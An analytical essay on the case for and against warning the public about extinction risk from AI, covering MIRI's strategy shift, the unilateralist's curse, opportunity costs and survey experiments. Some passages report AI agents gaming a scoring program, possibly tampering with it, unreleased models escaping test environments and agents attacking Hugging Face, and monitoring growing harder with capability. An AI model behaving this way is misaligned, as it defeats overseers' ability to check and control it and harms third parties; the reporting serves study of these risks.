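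The two sides rely on evidence about different audiences, and each could be right about its own. Soares has mostly talked to officials and experts, who have the time to follow an argument and some power to act on it. The organisers are thinking of people who will give the subject a few minutes and want to know what it has to do with them.

The charge of dishonesty also applies to fewer people than Soares's list implies. Many people sincerely think that talk of extinction is overblown and that the harm chatbots do to children is urgent, and they are candid when they talk about the children. A campaigner who fears extinction can also start with the children without being dishonest, if she cares about them and tells anyone who asks that she fears something worse. She misleads people only when she lets them think that harm to children is her only worry.

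## Waiting until there is a plan

Alarming people before anyone knows what they should do can make things worse, even if the campaigner is honest about her fears. Before 2023, many people in AI safety gave this as their reason for not seeking a mass audience.

### The case for delay

The people who answered Freitas-Groff in 2017 compared working on AI safety with working on climate change in 1900. They argued that nearly all the harm lay in the future, and that so little was known about how to make an AI safe that there was hardly anything to tell the public. Freitas-Groff no longer saw a clear case for banning even lethal autonomous weapons, which already existed in some form, because a forum post had persuaded him that their effects might be closer to neutral than he had thought.

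He was only half convinced. He thought governments could already encourage the main developers to coordinate and could regulate AI weapons without banning them, and that the systems set up for this might be useful later. He also did not accept that winning over the public would backfire. He thought confrontational outreach causes polarisation but careful, friendly outreach need not, and that the benefits might outweigh the harm from some bad explanations. He granted that talking to the public about superintelligence might not help yet, but wondered whether people should prepare for when it was near. The comparison with 1900 supports waiting only while superintelligence is far off.

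The argument came up again in 2022, when somebody asked on a forum why AI safety had no public face. The commenter who answered most fully said nobody could explain how public awareness would help. He argued that awareness is hard to reverse and that public pressure is imprecise. If safety depends on achieving something very specific that researchers can't yet describe, public pressure is unlikely to bring it about. Even a simple demand to slow AI down leaves open what to slow, where and how. He wanted anyone proposing a campaign to explain how it would help, how it might fail, and whether it would rule out better plans later.

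The person who had asked replied that attention brings money and recruits, even when the subject becomes political. The commenter answered with an example in which 20 people know enough to judge grant applications, and they receive 200, of which 20 are promising. If publicity raises the total to 2,000 and the number of promising ones to 40, the judges may find no more good projects than before, because they have so many bad ones to read.

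Yet he also thought the existing level of communication was unlikely to be ideal, and that some broader effort was probably desirable. He guessed that it should be aimed at particular groups, but admitted that he had no good plan for it.

Others in the discussion doubted that public awareness was so dangerous. Someone who worked on communicating the risk pointed out that books, newspaper articles and talks with millions of views had changed little so far. If a best-seller can barely move public opinion, a beginner's first article is unlikely to do irreversible damage. This makes it safer to experiment, but it also means a campaign needs a lot of work to achieve anything.

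Another participant wrote that the Obama administration had cut mercury pollution with little public attention but had made little progress on carbon dioxide, which everybody argued about. Someone replied that the difficulty came first, and that carbon dioxide became a public issue because no government could cut it without hurting many businesses. The same may be true of AI. A modest reporting rule might pass quietly, but a worldwide halt would cost powerful companies so much that they would fight it in public whether or not campaigners had spoken first.

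Both the 2017 and the 2022 arguments for delay rely on the undefended assumption that a plan will probably arrive in time to be used. If it won't, waiting for one means never warning anyone.

### A missing solution and a missing demand

Freitas-Groff's correspondents told him that there were no worked-out policy demands because nobody knew how to program AI to be safe. But a government could halt the development of dangerous AI without knowing how to align it, provided that it could identify the dangerous projects and stop them. Similarly, a council can close a dangerous bridge before any engineer knows how to repair it, as long as the council knows that the bridge may fall and can keep drivers off it.

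For people who favour a halt, the lack of a technical solution is therefore a reason to speak. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) called an "extinction-level catastrophe" extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended work on the most capable AI systems, and gave this as its reason for informing policymakers and the public. Its leaders did not claim to have a solution. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the halt should last long enough "for the world to find some realistic path forward".

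This argument depends on alignment research being slow. A commenter on MIRI's strategy announcement who shared MIRI's outlook wrote that he would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" if he expected a solution in time. If researchers were about to solve alignment, a long halt would delay the benefits of AI for little gain in safety.

A halt is also a less complete plan than the bridge example suggests. MIRI conceded that regulators might find it hard to tell when development could safely resume. Soares proposed giving up on building general AI from scratch and working instead on copying human brains in software or enhancing human intelligence, where he thought success would be easier to recognise. MIRI's leaders had long preferred to look for a technical solution because an international agreement would so obviously be hard to get and enforce. Even after changing their minds,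 they thought policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, though they knew of nothing better.

Someone who insists on waiting for a plan should therefore say whether she means one that would work if governments adopted it, or one that they would probably adopt. The second kind may never exist unless the public hears the warning first.

Waiting makes more sense for people who want detailed safety standards, because a regulator cannot enforce a test that nobody has invented. Lisa Thiergart, who dissented from MIRI's change of strategy, thought that working out how to regulate AI with scientifically sound measurements should be a priority for the next one to two years. But she was arguing about what MIRI should work on, and the public could be told that good tests are lacking.

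### What the AI companies can do so far

By late 2026, researchers could train AI models out of many kinds of bad behaviour, as long as they could measure the behaviour first. The most striking evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In that study, AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did alignment research on ten known problems, including deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and obeying harmful requests when tricked.

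Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it on a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

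Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the humans tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, since the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a human $150, so a company could afford to run many agents.

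A second experiment was closer to what the companies hope to do, which is to use one AI to align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65 per cent. The released version, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent. This is encouraging, but the audit covered only the ten problems Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

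Yudkowsky and Soares fear a different danger, that an AI will do something nobody foresaw in a situation nobody tested. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no target to work toward if a problem is too new or too rare to have a test. They also worry that some failures will appear only when an AI works on its own for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than the AI's other abilities.

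Another difficulty is that the AI doing the research may be untrustworthy. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method in case it scored higher by chance. Chen and colleagues caught these cases and reported none as successes. However, they say the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring.

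The companies' own statements from the autumn of 2026 also describe unfinished work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring detailed safety documentation before any frontier model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which it learns from rewards, could continue. Ideally this documentation would amount to a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those engineers make in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and admitted that it would be hard to be as rigorous about AI, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

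In November OpenAI let four outside organisations begin to check some of its work. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, had just begun a planned four-month study of whether OpenAI's training had rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests could provoke them to do it, and whether they had already tried it inside the company. Apollo would also examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Good answers to all four questions would be reassuring about the models Apollo examined, but they would be little evidence about a future superintelligence.

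On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement about how far superintelligence should be allowed to exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Altman and Brockman also argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, the technical plan would need to limit capability as well as solve alignment.

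Anthropic had announced a few hours earlier that it would postpone the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He said the delay would last longer if Anthropic was still dissatisfied in January. Six weeks may be enough to strengthen safeguards on one model, but nobody at either company claimed to have a method that would probably keep a superintelligence under control.

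### How long is it worth waiting?

The simple model below shows how much depends on when a plan is likely to arrive. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody can measure the real ones.

Let T0 be the value of telling the public now and T1 the value of telling them once there is a plan. Suppose that a plan arrives at a constant rate g, and that the chance to act is lost at a constant rate h, perhaps because someone builds a system that nobody can stop. These rates are roughly the chance of each event in a year. The probability that the plan comes first is g/(g + h). Someone who waits gets T1 if it does and nothing if it doesn't, so waiting is worth T1 × g/(g + h). Ignoring any preference for benefits that come sooner, this is better than telling now only if:

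T1/T0 > 1 + h/g

If g is 0.1 and h is 0.2, a plan takes ten years to arrive on average, and the chance to act lasts five years on average. The plan comes first one time in three, so waiting is better only if telling people with a plan is worth more than three times as much as telling them without one.

The table keeps g at 0.1 and changes how quickly the chance to act disappears.

| Even odds that the chance is lost within | h, per year | T1/T0 must exceed |
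|---|---:|---:|
| 35 years | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| 9 years | 0.08 | 1.8 |
| 3.5 years | 0.2 | 3 |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 4.5 |

The first row resembles the situation Freitas-Groff's correspondents thought they were in. With decades to spare, it would be worth waiting for a plan even if it made the warning only slightly more useful. If the chance to act ends when human-level general AI arrives, the second row matches an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, whose median forecast put such AI nine years away. Someone could therefore have favoured waiting in 2017 and speaking in 2026 without changing their opinion of the public.

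Optimism about research has the opposite effect. One commenter on MIRI's announcement thought that researchers might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The commenter estimated that only ten to 20 people had tried an original approach, and argued that great scientific ideas have often arrived suddenly after decades of confusion, as special relativity did. If g were 0.3 and h still 0.2, the warning would need to be only about 1.7 times as valuable with a plan as without one.

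The formula assumes that telling people now does at least some good. If it does harm, T0 is negative, and waiting is better than telling now, however unlikely a plan is. The 2022 commenter thought a careless campaign could easily do harm. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an early warning helps or harms, and estimating g and h would not resolve it.

The formula also assumes that the warning affects neither rate, which is unlikely. Suppose that an early warning helps only if a plan follows, and that the plan is worth 90 points if it arrives in time. With g at 0.1 and h at 0.2, someone who waits can expect 30 points.

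- If telling people now doubles g, because more researchers and diplomats start work on the problem, the plan comes first half the time and telling is worth 45 points.
- If it doubles h instead, because more companies join the race, telling is worth only 18.
- If it doubles both, telling and waiting are worth the same.

Campaigners for a slowdown hope to halve h, which would also be worth 45 points. But if a plan cannot exist without public support, g is zero for as long as everyone stays quiet, so waiting isn't justified however good the plan would be.

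The model can also account for the worry that awareness is irreversible. An early alarm might leave people so tired or divided that they respond badly when a plan arrives. In the example where telling the public doubles g, the warning would still be worthwhile unless this damage reduced the plan's value by more than a third.

The choice between warning the public now and waiting for a plan is less stark in practice, because plans develop gradually. Someone who warns people this year can ask them to support a better demand next year, if they are still paying attention.

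### The unilateralist's curse

A researcher who has decided to speak should still wonder why others who know as much as she does have kept quiet. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a livestock farmer, imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, where there were virtually none in the wild. He thought a few rabbits would do little harm and provide some hunting. Many others could have imported rabbits and hadn't, but one person's misjudgment was enough, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

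Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate a general problem. Suppose several well-meaning people could each take some action alone, and each independently guesses whether it would do good. Whoever has the most favourable opinion of the action will be the one who takes it, and that opinion is likely to be too favourable. Auctions have the same problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

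If each of N people has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose 20 groups are considering a harmful disclosure, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of thinking it beneficial. There is about a 12 per cent chance (0.9^20) that all 20 stay silent, and so about an 88 per cent chance that at least one speaks, even though none of them is reckless, as each would judge correctly nine times out of ten.

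An individual speaker should imagine that everyone else has considered the disclosure and decided against it, because only then does her decision determine whether it happens. If she still thinks disclosure would do good, she has a better reason to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that in a simple case with four people, each should act only if her estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. Someone deciding alone could act on any estimate above zero.

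They also propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They could share their reasons, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that there may be a moral case for giving everyone affected by the action a vote. For a warning about extinction, that would include the whole public, and asking them to vote on whether to hear the warning would reveal it. A researcher could still ask people whether they would generally want to know about a danger that experts had not agreed how to prevent.

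*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already conform too much, because they are loyal to their friends and because those who dissent may lose funding or promotion. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. The essay concludes that anyone who wants others to stay silent should identify the harm that speaking would do, instead of relying on a general suspicion of people who act alone.

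Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the ones who were wrong. They add that acting alone may look good in the historical record because people were so deferential that a little excess boldness brought them closer to the right amount. It is hard to judge whether the people who know most about AI are too deferential today. When most of the field advised against public outreach, a junior researcher who ignored the advice could lose the respect of people who might hire or fund her.

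Two of the model's assumptions also fit AI safety poorly. One is that everybody wants the same thing. A commenter on the essay noted that many of Ellsberg's silent colleagues had taken part in what the papers revealed. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company may keep quiet for fear of losing his job or shares, and his silence is then weak evidence of what is good for the public.

The other assumption is that the groups make their mistakes independently. In a small field where people read the same websites and apply to the same donors, groups are likely to make the same mistakes. If all 20 groups shared the same errors, the chance of a mistaken disclosure would be 10 per cent instead of 88. But their silence would also be much weaker evidence, because 20 identical judgments provide no more information than one.

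Society often has ways of catching individual mistakes. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. She can pass it on to the next stage because later trials would test for them. Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most where these protections are missing, and he cites future AI as a rare but extreme risk from a new and under-regulated technology.

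His advice about AI seems to apply more strongly to those who build it than to those who warn about it. If five companies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one would build it is about 41 per cent. There may be nobody able to correct that mistake afterwards. But editors, rival experts and politicians can each dismiss a mistaken warning.

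The curse can also work in reverse, when one person can block something that everyone else thinks is good. For example, a joint warning from all the leading researchers might fail because one famous researcher refused to sign. Armstrong notes that people who can block a project should make the opposite correction and assume it is better than it looks to them.

The argument from the unilateralist's curse loses most of its force once somebody has spoken, because it concerns actions where all that matters is whether at least one person takes them. In 2010 a group might have been able to bring the fear of AI to a mass audience for the first time. After the letter, the TIME article and the statement of 2023, another group could only affect how many people heard about the danger and how well they understood it. The curse still matters for things nobody has made public, such as technical details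 that would help someone build a dangerous system.

### Waiting for a frightening incident

Some people think the public will be ready to listen after an AI does something alarming, whether or not anyone has a plan by then. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* looked forward to such scares after the early version of Microsoft's Bing Chat behaved aggressively and caused an uproar in the press. It gives two examples of people whose views had shifted. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI's intelligence, had become more worried about its dangers, particularly because companies were releasing it so hastily. The podcast host Russ Roberts, formerly very sceptical, seemed to have been largely won over. These examples did not come from a systematic review.

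The essay advised preparing for the next scare rather than staying silent until it came. Its author feared a repeat of the climate debate, in which about half the American public became more sceptical as the evidence grew stronger. Speakers therefore needed to practise explaining the danger without talking down to people or claiming too much certainty. MIRI had a similar reason to prepare laws and precedents early, so that governments could build on them if a major but survivable disaster alarmed the public.

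People can draw different lessons from the same incident. If AI agents break out of a test environment and attack another company, some people will conclude that the company needs better security, and others that nobody can reliably control such agents. Someone who has never heard the argument about losing control of AI has little reason to consider the second possibility. Waiting for a scare also works only if the scare comes before the catastrophe and is bad enough to notice but not too bad to recover from.

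Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the attack as evidence that the risks were growing. It also cited early signs that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the most serious level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The same day, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment.

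By September, Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with his staff and hoped that rival companies would join. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, linked this to disclosures about agents breaking out of their test environments, and to resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers. The incidents and the warnings reached Altman at about the same time, so it is hard to know how much either would have achieved alone.

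According to UA.News, Amodei insisted that no safety incident had caused Anthropic's delay in November. If so, a company can slow down without having an accident of its own. But Anthropic had sold shares to the public 11 days earlier, which gave him a reason to reassure investors that nothing had gone wrong.

These events are better evidence about companies than about the public. A company may pause because it fears lawsuits or cannot secure its computers, even if public opinion has not changed. OpenAI also had a written threshold for judging Astra, which supports the advice to prepare in advance. But these events cannot show what happens when the public is not warned, because by the summer of 2026 people had been warning it loudly for more than three years.

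## What public outreach takes from other work

A warning can do some good and still be a mistake if the people giving it could have done more good another way. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative to it. When an alignment researcher spends a Friday with a journalist, the opportunity cost is whatever she would have figured out that day. Outreach about AI risk uses the time and money of the fairly small number of people who work on the problem. It also uses some of the public's attention, which critics would rather see go to harms AI is already causing.

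### The cost of a researcher's year

Few people can do original alignment research, and those who can are hard to replace. If survival depends mainly on whether they finish in time, every hour they spend on podcasts lowers the chance of survival. One commenter on MIRI's change of strategy supported some policy work but worried about a growing push towards it. They wanted the field to put more of its effort into people developing their own angles on the problem.

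A move into outreach can also reduce research by people who don't make the move themselves. Another commenter complained that MIRI had demoralised young people who might have solved alignment, by seeming to have given up. Someone replied that they had been demoralised too but would carry on. They thought MIRI should do what it believes will work, rather than keep up an approach it doubts so that others will try it.

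However, many of the people who do outreach would not otherwise be doing alignment research. MIRI's communications team hired a former English teacher, and John Sherman was a video producer, so their moves into outreach took very little away from alignment research. Publicity can also attract donors and recruits, although extra applicants help only if someone has time to pick out the good ones.

Someone who expects superintelligence in three years and a solution in 20 loses almost nothing by leaving research for outreach, because research that arrives too late is worth little. AI may reduce the loss further, since agents can already do some alignment research far more cheaply than people, at least on problems that have a clear test. If companies can buy that kind of research cheaply, it matters most to keep people working on problems that nobody knows how to test. *The current bottleneck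 is political will* extends the argument to policy research, claiming that AI governance already has enough ideas and needs policymakers who will act on them.

A simple example shows when it pays to move one person from research to outreach. Its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose that 600 people do alignment research, and call what each of them does in a year one unit. Their work is worth something only if the field solves alignment before anyone builds superintelligence, and the chance of that is q. One researcher leaves for a year of outreach and attracts enough money and recruits to replace 0.4 units. The field has lost 0.6 units, worth 0.6q. But if her outreach also persuades governments to slow AI down a little, it raises q by some small amount d, which makes everyone else's research more valuable, by about 600d in total. The move pays if:

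600d > 0.6q, or d > q/1000

If q is 50 per cent, she has to raise it by 0.05 of a percentage point; if q is 10 per cent, by 0.01 of a point. A team of 13 such people would need to add 0.65 of a point in the first case and 0.13 in the second. Nobody knows how to detect changes this small. If publicity speeds up the race to build AI, d is negative and everyone else's research loses value too.

The answer depends even more on who moves from research to outreach. If she would have produced only 0.3 units of research, the 0.4 units she attracts more than replace her work, so the move is worthwhile even if no government listens. If she is one of the few people with an original idea, and a year of her research is worth 50 ordinary ones, she would have to raise q by about 80 times as much as an ordinary researcher to justify the move. By this reasoning, the field would move its good writers into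 outreach but keep its best researchers in research.

### MIRI changes its work

MIRI went further and changed from a research institute into one that mainly does policy and communication. Its leaders had already lost most of their hope in alignment research, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made the time left look shorter. Meanwhile, the public and officials were listening. In the example's terms, MIRI had lowered its estimate of q and raised its estimate of d. It described its communications work as a means to the international halt it wanted.

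Lisa Thiergart's dissent was partly about opportunity cost. She agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation, but she thought its comparative advantage over the medium to long term was research, and she wanted it to hire more empirical researchers. A reader of the organisation's announcement asked how confident MIRI was that an institute built for foundational research could make a difference in policy.

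The change was slow to produce results. MIRI spent much of 2024 hiring and training, and the book and several governance papers were still in progress at the end of that year. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, which is within the range of $5.4 million to $7.7 million it spent each year from 2019 to 2024. The institute mostly moved money from one kind of work to another rather than increasing its budget, so it is unusually easy to see what work the change displaced.

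The institute projected a 2026 budget of about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations. Most of the research is governance work, such as how to track AI chips and verify a treaty, though the institute still supports a small amount of technical alignment research. By its own account, it mainly gave up a programme its leaders had already lost hope in. Someone who thinks they lost hope too early will consider the loss greater.

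MIRI spent much of 2025 on the book, which cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares drew millions of views. MIRI also published a draft international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited MIRI's chief executive to testify.

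MIRI's output increased in 2026. MIRI (2026) announced in March that its communications team had grown from five people to 13. By the end of June it had published an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, calling for the United States to lead a global halt, and its governance team had six new papers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. It had also started AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026).

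### How would MIRI know whether it worked?

Most of the results MIRI reports are signs that people noticed. MIRI observed that reporters asked worried questions at a White House press briefing after Yudkowsky's TIME article. Representative Brad Sherman held up the book at a congressional hearing in January 2026 and referred to it the next month when he announced a bill on keeping AI controllable. Soares was one of six panellists at a public debate on AI hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended the evening by endorsing a treaty banning superintelligence.

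MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence. Members of Congress had told its staff that the book influenced their thinking, but MIRI could not yet say whether they would act on it. At a forum he hosted on 30 April 2026, about three years after MIRI began talking to the public, Senator Bernie Sanders said that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. A bill and a senator's forum are more than MIRI had achieved in Congress before 2023, but they are still far short of a treaty.

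The institute has also been slow to measure its own work. In December 2025 it was still looking for someone to assess which arguments and kinds of communication worked. The following June it reported that a talk Soares gave at Harvard had "made waves", based on a survey of the audience's views before and after the talk, but its newsletter gave no figures.

When MIRI asked for donations on a forum for effective altruists, one reader wanted a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. He asked which projects had been great successes, how MIRI could tell they had met their goals, and how it knew the goals were worth meeting. He pointed out that other charities also change course and run unusual projects, and still have to answer such questions.

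An employee, speaking for himself, replied that MIRI tries many things that each have a small chance of working, and that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less. He called both the book and the institute's earlier theoretical work on agents a "slam dunk". He thought its research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, though it produced essentially nothing.

This is an honest answer, but a donor could not use it to compare outreach with research, because the employee judged the book a success without saying what it had changed. But the theoretical research was no easier to measure. He rated it highly because other researchers took up its ideas, which is also a sign that people noticed. Anyone who says MIRI should have stayed in research is therefore comparing two uncertain benefits.

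It is easier to check whether the new strategy brought in money. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI's first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million, though MIRI had hoped for $6 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and matching funds added $1.6 million. The fundraiser was still MIRI's largest. More than half of the donors were new, and the new donors gave 38 per cent of the $1.8 million. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.

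A communications strategy can evidently fund itself, at least for a while. This does not show that outreach increased total funding for AI safety, because some of MIRI's donors might otherwise have given to another safety group.

### How many people do each kind of work

No trustworthy figure exists for how much the field spends on public communication or how many people work on it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* provides the closest estimate. It put the equivalent of about 300 full-time people on technical AI safety in 2022 and 100 on non-technical work, rising to about 600 and 500 by 2025. The non-technical group includes governance researchers as well as advocates, so only some of them talk to the public. One reader thought the count missed dozens of organisations and was probably much too low.

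Technical research doubled over those three years while the rest of the field grew fivefold, so outreach and policy grew without shrinking research. They may still have slowed its growth if some of the 400 additional people would have made good researchers.

A member of an American advocacy group made a narrower count, of people working on AI governance in the United States. He found about 200 researchers and 56 advocates, counting both press officers and lobbyists as advocates. He was arguing that the field should move people and money from research to advocacy. He did not publish his list of names, but he built it from public information and said he would consider sharing it with people who doubted his method. Even if he missed half the advocates, researchers would still outnumber them.

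### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of public warnings worry more that the public can follow only so many stories about AI, so that every story about extinction takes the place of one about biased hiring software, deepfake pornography or lost jobs. Those harms have victims now, and governments already know some ways to reduce them. Some critics add that talk of extinction suits technology companies, because it turns attention from what their products do today to what future ones might do.

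Nature's editors argued in 2023 that people should "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as their headline put it. *Big bang, low bar* reports that they called stories about existential risk fearmongering and wanted serious discussion of "actual risks". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee agreed that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers, though the committee would not rule out a catastrophe. The paper objects that neither side of this argument pays enough attention to poorer countries. It points to Kenya, which suffered from organised misinformation before chatbots existed.

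The claim was still in dispute in September 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the view that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented social, political, economic and environmental harms. Their complaint is about institutions. For example, a regulator that sets up an office for catastrophic risks may have nobody left to examine hiring software, whatever the public thinks.

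The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms holds only if politicians are concentrating on future dangers, are doing so because of that talk, and are putting less effort into present harms as a result. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines these steps and finds the argument largely unsupported. Attention to immediate harms has not fallen, and in some cases has grown along with discussion of extinction.

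That is evidence against the idea that warnings about extinction dramatically crowded out attention to present harms. But attention to nearly everything about AI grew after ChatGPT, and present harms might have received even more of it if nobody had mentioned extinction. An experiment can avoid this problem by comparing people who are shown warnings about extinction with similar people who are not.

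### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online surveys with a total of 10,800 people. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. The participants came from Prolific, a research recruitment website, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

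People in the treatment groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in subject matter.

Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. The first survey asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, a measure Hoes and Gilardi called "capability". They later thought this question mixed up two things, so the second survey asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third survey used all three questions.

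The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings, in points on the scale. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat an effect as established only if the P value is below 0.05.

| What people rated | Survey | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
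| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five. They did not generally make people less worried about immediate harms, and in February they seem to have made them slightly more worried. People in the June survey thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

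The exception is the May survey, in which people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. The critics would predict this drop, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The June survey did not reproduce it, but Hoes and Gilardi's figures for June are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible. The surveys also differed in that people rated one statement of each kind in May and all of them in June.

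Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. That is a fair reading of the results, and more careful than the article's title. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* notes that Hoes called the extinction story "sci-fi doom" when she announced the findings, so any bias she had was probably towards finding that it distracts people from present problems.

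### Front pages and hearings

The experiments measured concern, and a participant can rate both deepfakes and extinction nine out of ten. But an editor who runs a story about extinction has to leave out another story, and a committee with time for one hearing on AI has to choose a subject. The first two surveys also asked people to rank outcomes, which does force a choice, but the article gives no effect sizes for the rankings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from being exposed to three years of coverage.

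*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that talk of extinction simply distracts individuals from present harms, but says they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, someone would have to compare newspapers or legislatures that took up extinction with similar ones that did not, and count what each did about present harms.

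Such a count might show that discussion of extinction displaces subjects that have nothing to do with AI. Sanders, for example, might otherwise have spent the time he gave to a forum on the existential threat on drug prices. The count might also show that an editor who hires a reporter to cover the extinction debate gets more stories about deepfakes as well, because the reporter follows AI every day.

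MIRI's AI StopWatch covers extinction alongside jobs, robots, privacy and the flood of low-quality AI content. Its writers hope that people who come to read about the other subjects will keep reading about the long-term risks.

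## What people believe after being told

MIRI's writers hope that people who follow AI news for stories about jobs will go on to read about extinction, but those who do may not change their minds. If a warning does affect them, they may come to believe that AI could kill everyone, worry about it, or make it a priority when they vote. These effects don't always occur together, just as someone in San Francisco may expect a severe earthquake but rarely fear it and choose a mayor for other reasons. Most survey questions about AI measure only one of belief, worry and priority, and people who quote the answers often assume the other two.

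### Naming AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory is a nonprofit that wants the public to know about such risks. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, it asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, with the most probable first. The question did not mention AI, and only 7 per cent of people named it. The others typically listed climate change, an asteroid strike or a pandemic.

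The group has repeated the question since. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share who named AI rose to 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in the summer of 2026. The answers "robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not.

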